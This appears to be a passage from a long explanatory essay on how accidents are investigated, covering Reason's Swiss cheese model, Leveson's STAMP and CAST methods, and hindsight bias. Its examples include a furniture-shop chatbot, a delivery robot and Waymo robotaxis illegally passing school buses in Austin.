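| Medium | Partly the system and partly people | A checklist for anyone who edits the help pages | 15% | 51% |
| Weak | People remembering or trying harder | Training staff to keep the help pages up to date | 82% | 43% |

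The two columns do not rank the two health systems, because the Australian sample contained only incidents in the most serious category, whereas nearly two-thirds of the Hong Kong cases were medication errors that could have caused death or permanent harm but had not necessarily done so. Strong recommendations were scarce in both studies. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of earlier research, puts their share at less than 7 per cent.

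The weak fixes probably follow from the causes that investigators name. Kwok and colleagues classed 46 per cent of the root causes as staff behaviour. In many reports, investigators accused staff of "violating" a policy when the staff had only forgotten a step. In Australia, 47 per cent of the causes concerned individual people and 19 per cent concerned the organisation, although investigators said in almost every report that they had taken a systems approach.

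An AI company can make a similar mistake without blaming any employee. Suppose the shop responds by adding "do not invent refund policies" to the chatbot's instructions. The instruction is easy to add and may help, but it relies on the model to comply every time, just as a poster about double checks relies on people to do them.

Changing the investigation method may not be enough to produce stronger fixes. England's National Health Service has replaced its old incident framework with one meant to look at whole systems, which became mandatory in autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one mental health trust. The newer reports involved patients and families more and contained more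 recommendations. But administrative measures, such as training and new policies, made up 82 per cent of the fixes under root cause analysis and 89 per cent under the new approach. The comparison covers only 14 reports, and the newer cases included more deaths, so it cannot show that the new approach is worse.

All these grades are predictions about which fixes will work. Kellogg and colleagues point out that nobody had run a trial of root cause analysis or of the solutions it produces. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement only 45 to 70 per cent of the recommendations.

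### How the Swiss cheese model developed

In the early 1970s the British psychologist James Reason was making tea when his cat started howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the mistake was far from random, because the two tasks were similar and he was doing them at the same time. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to Reason's interest in everyday slips like this one. When Reason defined human error in 1990, he explicitly excluded failures due to chance.

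By then Reason was also studying disasters such as Chernobyl, where an operator's mistake explained only part of what had happened. In 1988 he compared an organisation's hidden weaknesses to pathogens in a body, which cause illness only when they combine with something else. He argued that senior people can create more of these weaknesses than junior people can, and that an organisation can look for them before an accident but can rarely predict an operator's slip.

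The picture dates from 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sat with Reason in a pub and drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin to represent the parts of an organisation. Reason added holes. Nuclear engineers already relied on "defence in depth", or placing several barriers between a hazard and the public. Reason and Wreathall extended the idea to managers, training and maintenance. Rob Lee later suggested the comparison with cheese, and Reason used it in a simplified drawing for doctors in 2000.

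In the best-known version, each slice is a safeguard and each hole is a weakness in it. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from a US government health research agency, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include a convention for labelling left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct spot while talking to the patient, and a check of that mark in the operating room. The mistake harms the patient only if it gets through every slice.

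Reason distinguished two sources of holes:

- **Active failures** are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a surgeon who skips the check.
- **Latent conditions** are weaknesses that exist before anything goes wrong, such as a timetable that leaves no time for the check.

He first called the second kind "latent errors". Wreathall persuaded him to change the name, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. The managers who let the shop's chatbot answer refund questions unsupervised had a good reason, since customers were waiting two days for a reply.

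The Swiss cheese model lost some content as it became simpler. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) reproduces two versions from a 1997 book by Reason. In the detailed version, a triangle beneath the barriers shows how organisational decisions affect working conditions, which lead to unsafe acts. It also has a path from the organisation directly to the barriers, for accidents in which no front-line worker did anything wrong. Hopkins gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples, because the crews did not contribute to either. The streamlined version, which Hopkins thinks is better known because it looks more like cheese, keeps the slices and labels some holes as latent conditions, but doesn't show where those conditions come from.

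Investigators who want to keep the organisation in view can use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which turns Reason's model into a set of categories. Manno (2014), in *Safety*, an article for a US Air Force Reserve unit, lists its four levels, which fit the chatbot as follows:

| Level | Possible finding at the furniture shop |
|---|---|
| Organisational factors | Directors cut the support team before testing the chatbot |
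| Unsafe supervision | Managers stopped requiring approval for refund replies |
| Preconditions | The search and the help pages used different words |
| Unsafe acts | An employee renamed the categories without checking the search |

HFACS prompts an investigator to look at all four levels, and its standard categories let an organisation compare many accidents. But it cannot supply facts the original investigators did not collect. Kwok and colleagues tried it on some of the Hong Kong reports but chose another system because the reports described some causes too vaguely to classify.

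### Do the holes line up by chance?

People often say that an accident happened because "the holes lined up", which sounds like bad luck. Popular accounts of the Swiss cheese model encourage this impression. Vliegrampfaro's *Swiss Cheese model* (2019), a page on a website about an air crash at Faro, Portugal, describes the slices as "randomly-holed". According to WordDisk's *Swiss cheese model*, the holes keep changing in size and position, and a failure occurs when they "momentarily" align.

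Kroll and colleagues make the same complaint about the Swiss cheese model, which they call an older way of thinking in which people assume that failure is random. They also warn that engineers using the model often multiply the small failure probabilities of several components and then ignore the tiny result.

The danger is easy to demonstrate. Suppose the shop puts four safeguards between its chatbot and a false promise. The search has to find the right policy, the model has to follow it, a second model checks the reply against the help pages, and an employee approves the reply. Each safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail on the same question is:

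0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625, or about 6 in a million

Now suppose that for 0.5 per cent of questions the help page itself is out of date. The search finds the old policy, the model repeats it, the second model confirms that the reply matches the page, and the employee looks up the same page and approves it. The chance of a false promise becomes:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00000625 = 0.005006, or about 5,000 in a million

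A false promise is about 800 times more likely because of the shared weakness. But an engineer testing each safeguard separately would see its failure rate rise only from 5 to about 5.5 per cent.

These numbers also affect what a reviewer should conclude when every safeguard fails. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the system has such a weakness, and she tests it with one question. If all four safeguards fail, Bayes' theorem raises her estimate to 89 per cent. She then has good reason to look for something the safeguards have in common, and it would be a mistake to credit the designers with having made the failure unlikely.

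Hopkins, defending Reason, says that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were missing, not because of an extremely improbable event. He acknowledges that barriers are often not independent, and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail, but says this is "not the fault of the model". Reason's own work supports Hopkins. Latent conditions come from decisions about budgets, staffing and design, and Reason thought organisations could find them in advance.

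Kroll and colleagues are therefore unfair to Reason but right about how people can misuse his picture. The popular drawing shows separate slices with nothing connecting them, so a reader has no reason to suspect an outdated help page behind all four. The detailed 1997 drawing is better because it shows one organisation beneath all the barriers, but it gives no procedure for finding which barriers share a weakness.

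### Where the model helps with AI

AI companies often rely on layers of safeguards. Kroll and colleagues list several, including training a model to behave as its developers want, testing it with hostile questions, filtering unsafe behaviour and monitoring the model after release. A reviewer using the Swiss cheese model lists every layer that should have stopped the harm and explains separately why each one did not.

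This routine makes it harder to accept rarity as the full explanation. In the drawing, an unusual question is the arrow that passes through the cheese, and the holes are weaknesses in the company's own safeguards. A review that finds only that the question was strange leaves out all of those safeguards. Because an accident depends on countless conditions, including the customer's decision to buy a mattress, Hopkins recommends concentrating on those that somebody can control.

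The model also makes near misses useful. If the shop runs all four safeguards on every question, even after one has objected, it can count the near misses, which are the questions that only one safeguard caught. If the safeguards failed independently, a million questions would produce about 475 near misses and 6 false promises that got through. With the outdated help pages, there would still be about 473 near misses, but around 5,000 false promises would get through. A company that finds more complete failures than near misses should suspect that its safeguards share a weakness. It can test for one directly by giving every safeguard the same difficult inputs and checking whether the safeguards fail together.

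A company can reduce the danger by making its safeguards less alike. The shop could have the second model check replies against the legal terms of sale instead of the help pages. A fifth check that used the same pages would barely help, although the simple multiplication would make the system look 20 times safer.

A reviewer who thinks only about holes risks adding more and more slices. AHRQ's *Root Cause Analysis* warns that calling particular holes "causes" can obscure how the layers relate, and mentions "systems analysis" as an alternative name for root cause analysis. The Swiss cheese model is also awkward to apply when every component does roughly what its designers intended, as in the Cruise crash.

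## What does STAMP look for instead of a root cause?

Nancy Leveson proposed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) in the early 2000s, partly to explain accidents in which every component works as designed. Investigators who use STAMP ask which limits on the system's behaviour would have prevented the harm, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and why the enforcement did not work.

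### An explosion without a failure

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), explains her model using an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. The plant had stopped briefly so that workers could replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor. Operators were restarting it by warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid everybody believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, and produced gas. A safety device then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

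Every safety device had worked as designed until the reactor burst. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years, but nobody had repeated the earlier tests showing that it did not react with ethylbenzene. Because of those tests, the accident could easily have been mistaken for a freak event, but the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion.

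In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces safety constraints, which are limits the whole system must respect, such as a maximum pressure in the reactor. Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts of a system interact and not only on the parts themselves. For example, the device that closed the outlet at Moerdijk was useful for stopping liquid but dangerous while gas was building up.

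Leveson uses "control" for anything that helps enforce a constraint, including relief valves, training, company standards and government inspections. These controls form a control structure, a hierarchy in which each level directs the one below and receives information back. At Moerdijk, the structure ran from the Dutch regulators through Shell's managers and the operators down to the equipment.

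Leveson writes in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* that all accidents have the same root cause, an inadequate control structure. By itself, this is no more informative than "it was an edge case", because in her model it is true of every accident by definition. An investigator still has to find out which controls were inadequate and why.

### How a control loop goes wrong

A control structure consists of loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, an organisation or a piece of software) gives commands to a process. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. Feedback from the process updates this model.

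Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes a US Air Force system with a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve as a backup. The operator commanded the first valve to open and the indicator lights came on, so the operator left the backup closed. But the lights showed only that power had reached the first valve. It had not opened, and the system exploded. The decision was reasonable given the operator's process model, which was wrong because the feedback was misleading.

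The delivery robot that fell off a rounded kerb has a similar loop. Its software is the controller, its estimate of the kerb's height is part of the process model, and its cameras supply feedback. Leveson distinguishes four ways in which a command, or the lack of one, can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Giving a command that creates a hazard | The software tells the robot to drive over a kerb that is too high |
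| Not giving a command that is needed | The software does not brake at the kerb |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes after the front wheels have left the kerb |
| Stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long | The software stops reversing before all the wheels are back on the pavement |

The investigator then looks for the reason. The software may have estimated the height correctly but applied a limit its designers had set too high. It may have classified the kerb as flat ground, or a camera may have sent its image too late. A motor could also have failed to carry out a correct command. Sometimes two controllers represent the same situation differently, as when a remote operator thinks a robot is waiting while its software is about to make it drive on.

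The manager who opens new districts is a controller too. Her process model included the belief that the training images covered the local kerbs. A report of the near miss three weeks earlier could have corrected it. An engineer who examines only the robot's loop will find an unusual kerb and a wrong estimate. In the manager's loop, the kerb's rarity matters much less, because she could have had the kerbs checked however uncommon they were.

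### The steps of CAST

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents with STAMP. Her 2019 handbook sets out five steps, which the software developer Joel Parker Henderson summarises in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*. The table shows these steps applied to the robot's fall.

| Step | What investigators do | A question that "rare edge case" leaves open |
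|---|---|---|
| 1. Assemble basic information | Define the system, its boundary, the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints, and list the events without blame | What should the robot do at any kerb it cannot judge? |
| 2. Model the control structure | Draw the controllers, commands and feedback that existed for this hazard | Who was responsible for keeping robots away from such kerbs? |
| 3. Analyse each component | Find out what each person, team or machine did, and why | Why did the manager think the district was ready? |
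| 4. Find flaws in the structure as a whole | Examine communication, safety records, culture, budgets and changes over time | Why did the near miss three weeks earlier change nothing? |
| 5. Recommend changes | Assign each change to somebody and check whether it works | How will the company know if robots still misjudge kerbs? |

The first step does the most to limit rarity's influence on the investigation. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The rounded kerb and the passing cyclist are part of that environment, so the investigator assumes that the robot will encounter them eventually, and their rarity doesn't change what it should have done.

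In the third step, investigators start with the physical process and work upwards, recording each controller's responsibilities, unsafe commands, process model and circumstances. These details help explain the Moerdijk operators' seemingly reckless decision to increase the heat when the reactor was already too hot. They had no training in starting the plant, they thought it was warming too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also expected alarms and changes in pressure during a restart.

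Investigators write down unanswered questions as they go. Leveson analysed Moerdijk from the Dutch Safety Board's published report, and where it lacked information she added the questions somebody should have asked. For example, the report doesn't explain why the automatic control system gave operators so little help during a restart. Outsiders studying an AI incident will usually also have to rely on incomplete published reports, so they may produce a better list of questions than of causes.

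### Why Leveson distrusts accident probabilities

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by probability and severity, because she thinks calculated probabilities are often wrong and can distract engineers from faults they could correct.

One reason is that a shared weakness can defeat several safeguards at once, as with the furniture shop's outdated help page. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal, India, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. A similar leak there had killed one person the year before. The refrigeration unit, gas scrubber, flare tower, water sprays and various instruments were all out of operation, which would have been very unlikely if the failures were independent. But the plant was losing money, and its managers had cut maintenance staff and switched off the refrigeration. They then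 raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 to 20 °C to match the warmer tanks.

Calculations based on failures also tend to leave out mistakes in the design. Before the Air Force explosion, analysts had correctly estimated that both relief valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered that the indicator lights might be wired wrongly. Leveson points out that if they had noticed the mistake, the right response would have been to fix it rather than assign it a probability.

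Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, reports that Boeing assumed the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would have one dangerous failure in 10 million flight hours. The batteries had two in the first 52,000 hours. If Boeing's assumption had been right, the chance of two or more failures that soon would have been about one in 74,000, so the assumption was almost certainly wrong.

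She also lists Chernobyl, Fukushima and the shuttle Challenger among systems with a calculated accident probability of one in a billion or less. She does not say whether she means per hour, per year or per flight, so the figure is hard to interpret. One in a billion per hour is about once in 114,000 years, which is close to the estimate that Fukushima discredited, of one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years. One in a billion per year would mean one accident in a billion years, which is a much stronger claim.

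Leveson proposes that engineers judge vulnerability instead, by asking whether an assumption behind the design could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, they should protect against that failure or at least monitor the assumption. For example, Shell could have checked for changes in its catalyst. Leveson concedes that plausibility is a stand-in for likelihood, but argues that people make fewer errors choosing between "possible" and "impossible" than estimating a number.

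Her boundary between the two is unclear. She is willing to ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft because it is so implausible, yet elsewhere she says engineers should consider any failure whose likelihood is not zero. A chatbot can receive almost any sentence, so under the stricter test engineers would have to consider practically everything.

Leveson's argument is most convincing against probabilities that engineers calculate from a system's components before it has run for long. She agrees that estimates are less controversial when there is enough historical data and neither the system nor its use has changed much. Her criticism therefore largely doesn't apply to Waymo's measured crash rates, although each software update makes the older data less relevant. A company also needs a crash rate to decide whether to keep its cars on the road during an investigation.

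### CAST applied to AI incidents

Walsh and Schulker (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied Leveson's approach to AI in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They examined 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, concentrating on those in which an AI system caused tangible harm or nearly did, and identified seven types of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injuries or deaths and property damage, often because a moving machine did not keep a minimum distance from something. People also lost freedom, income or benefits, often because a system imposed a sanction or withheld a benefit.

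A hundred incidents with different circumstances involved only 14 hazards. Investigators could use these hazards as reference classes when a company calls a new incident unprecedented. The number is small partly because the categories are broad, since almost any collision involves a failure to keep a minimum distance.

Walsh and Schulker then used CAST to analyse the American healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it relied on past costs. A health system used its scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile joined automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. The control structure has four controllers:

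| Controller | Contribution to the harm | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect substitute for need | They could not see how it worked and had no feedback on its results |
| Engineers | Chose that substitute | They knew little about the medical and social context, lacked a better measure and had no feedback |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It predicted insurance claims, not medical needs |
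| Doctors | Did not enrol those patients either | They trusted the algorithm and showed a similar bias |

Walsh and Schulker made four recommendations:

- Include medical experts and people from varied backgrounds when designing and reviewing the algorithm.
- Predict something closer to health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
- Publish anonymised results so that people can monitor them.
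- Try other ways of dividing the work between the algorithm and doctors.

They warn that giving doctors more control would help only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias.

A good root cause analysis would probably have found the cost data too, and replacing it may be the most valuable of the four changes. The control structure makes it easier to see that administrators, engineers and doctors all lacked feedback. If the health system replaced the cost data but still did not compare how ill the enrolled patients were, a new disparity could go unnoticed for just as long.

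Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews or internal documents to support the reasons in the table, so the reasons are best treated as hypotheses. This is also an easy case for arguing against rarity, because the algorithm affected patients continually and nobody could plausibly have called the harm rare.

### Reusing an analysis made before release

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's model before an accident. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

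1. Identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Go through every command and record how it could be unsafe in each of the four ways.
4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to those unsafe commands.

Analysts record which hazards each unsafe command could create. Mylius suggests that the results could help AI companies prepare for and respond to incidents, because an investigator can trace an incident back through these links.

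According to Henderson's summary, an investigator should check whether the analysis contains the scenario that occurred, as in theory it should. If it doesn't, the analysts missed something. If it does, either the company never put an effective control in place, or a later change made the control ineffective.

If the robot company's analysis has no entry for kerbs of an unfamiliar shape, the company needs to improve the analysis and should ask what else the analysts missed. If there is an entry but nobody collected the images it required, the investigator should find out who decided not to collect them. If the company collected images for its first district and then expanded into a second, it needs a rule that requires a new check for every expansion.

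Because the document was written before the accident, it also provides evidence about foreseeability that isn't affected by hindsight. If it describes the scenario, the company cannot claim that nobody foresaw it. A scenario missing from the document may still have been foreseeable, since a more careful analyst might have found it. An investigator would value this evidence, but the company's lawyers may dislike having it on record.

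Perhaps few AI companies have anything comparable to consult. Mylius reports that the leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He cites a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to a service's reliability. They found defects, and Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but Google was judging its own work and already knew about the incidents.

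### Objections to the method

The most practical objection is the amount of work. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested STPA on three AI systems. One case required monthly meetings with researchers for eight months, and another required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A company whose chatbot gives thousands of bad answers a week cannot investigate each one this thoroughly. *Root Cause Analysis? You're Doing It Wrong*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts that draws closely on Leveson's handbook, argues that people can learn more by analysing fewer accidents in greater depth. The company would then have to choose its cases well, and it might never choose a failure it had dismissed as rare.

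Leveson also cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, a standard method in which analysts consider deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team, which worked after the fire but did not know about it, found the flaw with less than half the people and time. The comparison covered only one plant and tested methods of predicting accidents rather than investigating them, so it does not show how much time or staff CAST requires. Leveson says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

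Critics can also object that the analyst chooses where the system ends. Walsh and Schulker's diagram stops at the administrators, so none of the recommendations is addressed to a regulator or insurer. Leveson's Moerdijk analysis continues up to the Dutch inspectors, who mainly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper. The boundary can therefore determine who appears responsible, much as a stop rule does in the five whys. But CAST requires investigators to state the boundary in the first step, so readers can see it and disagree.

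Managers may find the results hard to use because CAST does not rank causes. In a comparison of several methods on the Moerdijk explosion, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018) described CAST's product as a comprehensive model of all the factors and how they interact. A manager who can make only two changes needs to know which factors matter most. Leveson recommends concentrating on systemic factors, such as poor feedback or pressure to produce, because they contribute to many different accidents. But a factor that contributes to many accidents may contribute only a little to each, and new training images could prevent more falls this year than a better safety culture would. The handbook includes setting priorities in its final step, which seems difficult without some estimate of likelihood.

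A neat diagram can also create false confidence. An arrow labelled "feedback" shows that information is supposed to flow, but not whether anybody reads it. Walsh and Schulker's diagram includes doctors who can enrol patients, but in practice the doctors trusted the algorithm. Leveson recognises the wider danger of false confidence and cites the inquiry into a British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, which found that the people assessing the aircraft had concentrated on showing it was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. CAST investigators are supposed to model the controls that existed at the time of the accident and explain why they were ineffective, which requires logs and interviews as well as the company's organisation chart.

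The hardest objection to using STAMP for AI is that nobody writes down most of what a trained model will do. Leveson argues that when software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, but their requirements were wrong or incomplete. A neural network learns much of its behaviour from data, so investigators may have no written requirements to examine. Even a simple safety constraint can hide this problem. Walsh and Schulker's constraint required the system to enrol high-risk patients, but the engineers had no direct measure of which patients were high-risk.

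Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA still worked for a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators. But analysts had to adapt them, because some models are opaque, their abilities are uncertain and people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. For example, people may argue about whether a generated image is offensive.

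One reply is to constrain the system around the model. Mylius argues that STPA is useful at this level even when nobody understands the model's inner workings. The furniture shop from the previous section could require that its chatbot never state refund terms that differ from the policy, and enforce this with software that copies the terms word for word. This works because the shop can define precisely what counts as misstating its refund policy. OpenAI would find it much harder to write an equivalent rule against flattery.

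With constraints of this kind, investigators also can't finish part of CAST's third step. They can ask an operator what she believed, and in ordinary software they can often read the process model from the program's variables, but a neural network has no labelled variable that records whether it classified a kerb as flat ground.

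## What does the new view of human error add?

CAST investigators have to explain why each person's decision seemed reasonable at the time, as Leveson did for the operators at Moerdijk. Supporters of the "new view" of human error, including Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Richard Cook, follow the same rule. Their work is relevant to rarity because investigators who conclude that "somebody made a mistake" can stop as early as those who conclude that "this was an edge case". Either explanation makes the trouble seem limited to one odd moment and the rest of the system seem sound.

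### Where an inquiry begins

In the new view, Dekker, Woods and Cook treat a mistake as a symptom of trouble in the system, so an investigator who finds a mistake still has to ask what made it likely. In the older view, which Dekker calls the bad apple theory, a system is basically safe until an unreliable person endangers it. The investigator looks for whoever broke a procedure, and managers retrain or dismiss that person.

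During the Second World War, for example, American bomber pilots who had just landed sometimes pulled up the wheels when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the switches for the wheels and flaps were nearly identical and sat side by side. He proposed putting a wheel-shaped knob on one and a flap-shaped knob on the other so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. If the air force had only dismissed the pilots, their replacements would have had to use the same two switches.

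The new view depends on local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given what they knew, wanted and attended to at the time. If an action looks absurd, the investigator has probably not yet found out what the person saw. Kroll and colleagues similarly recommend starting from the assumption that operators acted in good faith and judged as well as their information allowed.

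Dekker and others also distinguish the work managers describe in procedures from the work people actually do. Employees who follow every rule can nearly stop a service, which is why unions use "working to rule" as a protest. A broken rule explains little until the investigator knows how often people break it when nothing goes wrong. If nurses skip a check on half of all shifts, the skipped check cannot by itself explain one death in five years.

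Cook, an anaesthetist, went further in a short 1998 essay, *How Complex Systems Fail*. Like Perrow, he argued that complex systems always run with faults present, and he added that they keep working because they have spare capacity and people compensate. An investigator will therefore find faults after any accident, but most of them were there before it. Cook concluded that naming a root cause is fundamentally wrong. That conclusion goes too far for simple cases like the bomber's switches, where one change fixed most of the problem. The essay also contains no data, but it is a useful warning to reviewers who assume that any fault they find must be the cause.

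### Hindsight bias

Cook also warned that people who know how an event ended judge those involved too harshly. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. In one, students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, based on the facts in the passage.

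| Ending | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened. They also changed their minds about which facts in the passage were relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated its likelihood.

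A 1995 study by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski comes closer to an incident review. They asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who considered the question before any flood, 24 per cent thought the precaution was necessary. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Warning people about hindsight bias made practically no difference, so reviewers probably won't avoid it just by trying to be fair.

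### When one safeguard feeds the other error

Hindsight makes an accident look foreseeable, while calling it rare has the opposite effect. A reviewer who worries about hindsight may accept that nobody could have known, dismissing every earlier warning as clear only in retrospect. A reviewer who distrusts claims of rarity may search the files until she finds a worried email, then conclude that everybody should have known.

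How foreseeable an event seems may depend on a person's role in it. Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor (1991) studied redundancies and found that workers who had lost their jobs called them less foreseeable than colleagues who had kept theirs did, while other local residents called them the most foreseeable. Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky later found in experiments that a very surprising outcome can reverse hindsight bias, so that people think they could never have expected it. An AI company's engineers may therefore sincerely feel that an accident was unforeseeable while the public sincerely feels that it was obvious, although neither study tested this.

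Evidence recorded before the event, such as an STPA analysis, can help settle the disagreement. There is an unusually good record of this kind for Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin, Texas.

### Waymo and the school buses

By January 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin more than 20 times in one school year, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped while a school bus signals that it is loading or unloading children.

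Waymo explained the fault to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drive it past the bus. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. Its engineers noticed that these passes were increasing, found the fault in October, and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

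On 20 November, Austin ISD wrote to Waymo's lawyers in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had counted 19 passes, including one while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the correction until the 17th, so these five are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

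The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, then asked whether Waymo had done so. Waymo refused the district's demand. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Checking either claim would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered.

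Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but its vehicles kept illegally passing school buses. There were two more incidents in mid-January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports another on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the software fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

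The dated documents make it possible to judge foreseeability separately for each pass:

| Pass | What people had already recorded | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Nothing public about this fault | She needs Waymo's tests of the August software |
| 12 January 2026 | The district's count of 19 passes, Topka's questions and the recall | Another pass was foreseeable, but a remote agent's part in it is harder to judge |
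| 25 March 2026 | The NTSB's account of the January pass as well | Another pass was foreseeable, and so was a wrong answer from an agent |

The district's letter described the exact hazard to the company almost eight weeks before the January pass, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. It is much stronger evidence than a vague memo that an investigator picks out of thousands after an accident. The absence of a record proves less, because a city with neither cameras nor witnesses would have had no reports whatever the cars did. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that catch illegal passes, while those from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing the car.

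### The agent who answered "No"

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the January pass, the one that headlines blamed on human error. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo.

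The Waymo sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Nobody crashed. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB's account does not establish this.

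The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. The passing cars could have hidden the stop arms, a still image could have caught the strobe lights between flashes, or the agent may have seen other drivers going past and assumed that the signals were off. Investigators should be able to test these guesses, because Waymo wrote in a letter that it logs every exchange between an agent and a car (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

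*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo puts the typical one-way delay for its American centres at 150 milliseconds, and the bus was apparently already showing its signals when the car stopped.

The agent's working conditions may matter more. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. Agents take questions from a shared pool, typically answer within seconds, and do not follow any car continuously. Waymo assesses them on correctness and handling time, and it told Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. An agent could reasonably learn to answer quickly and to expect the car to catch mistakes.

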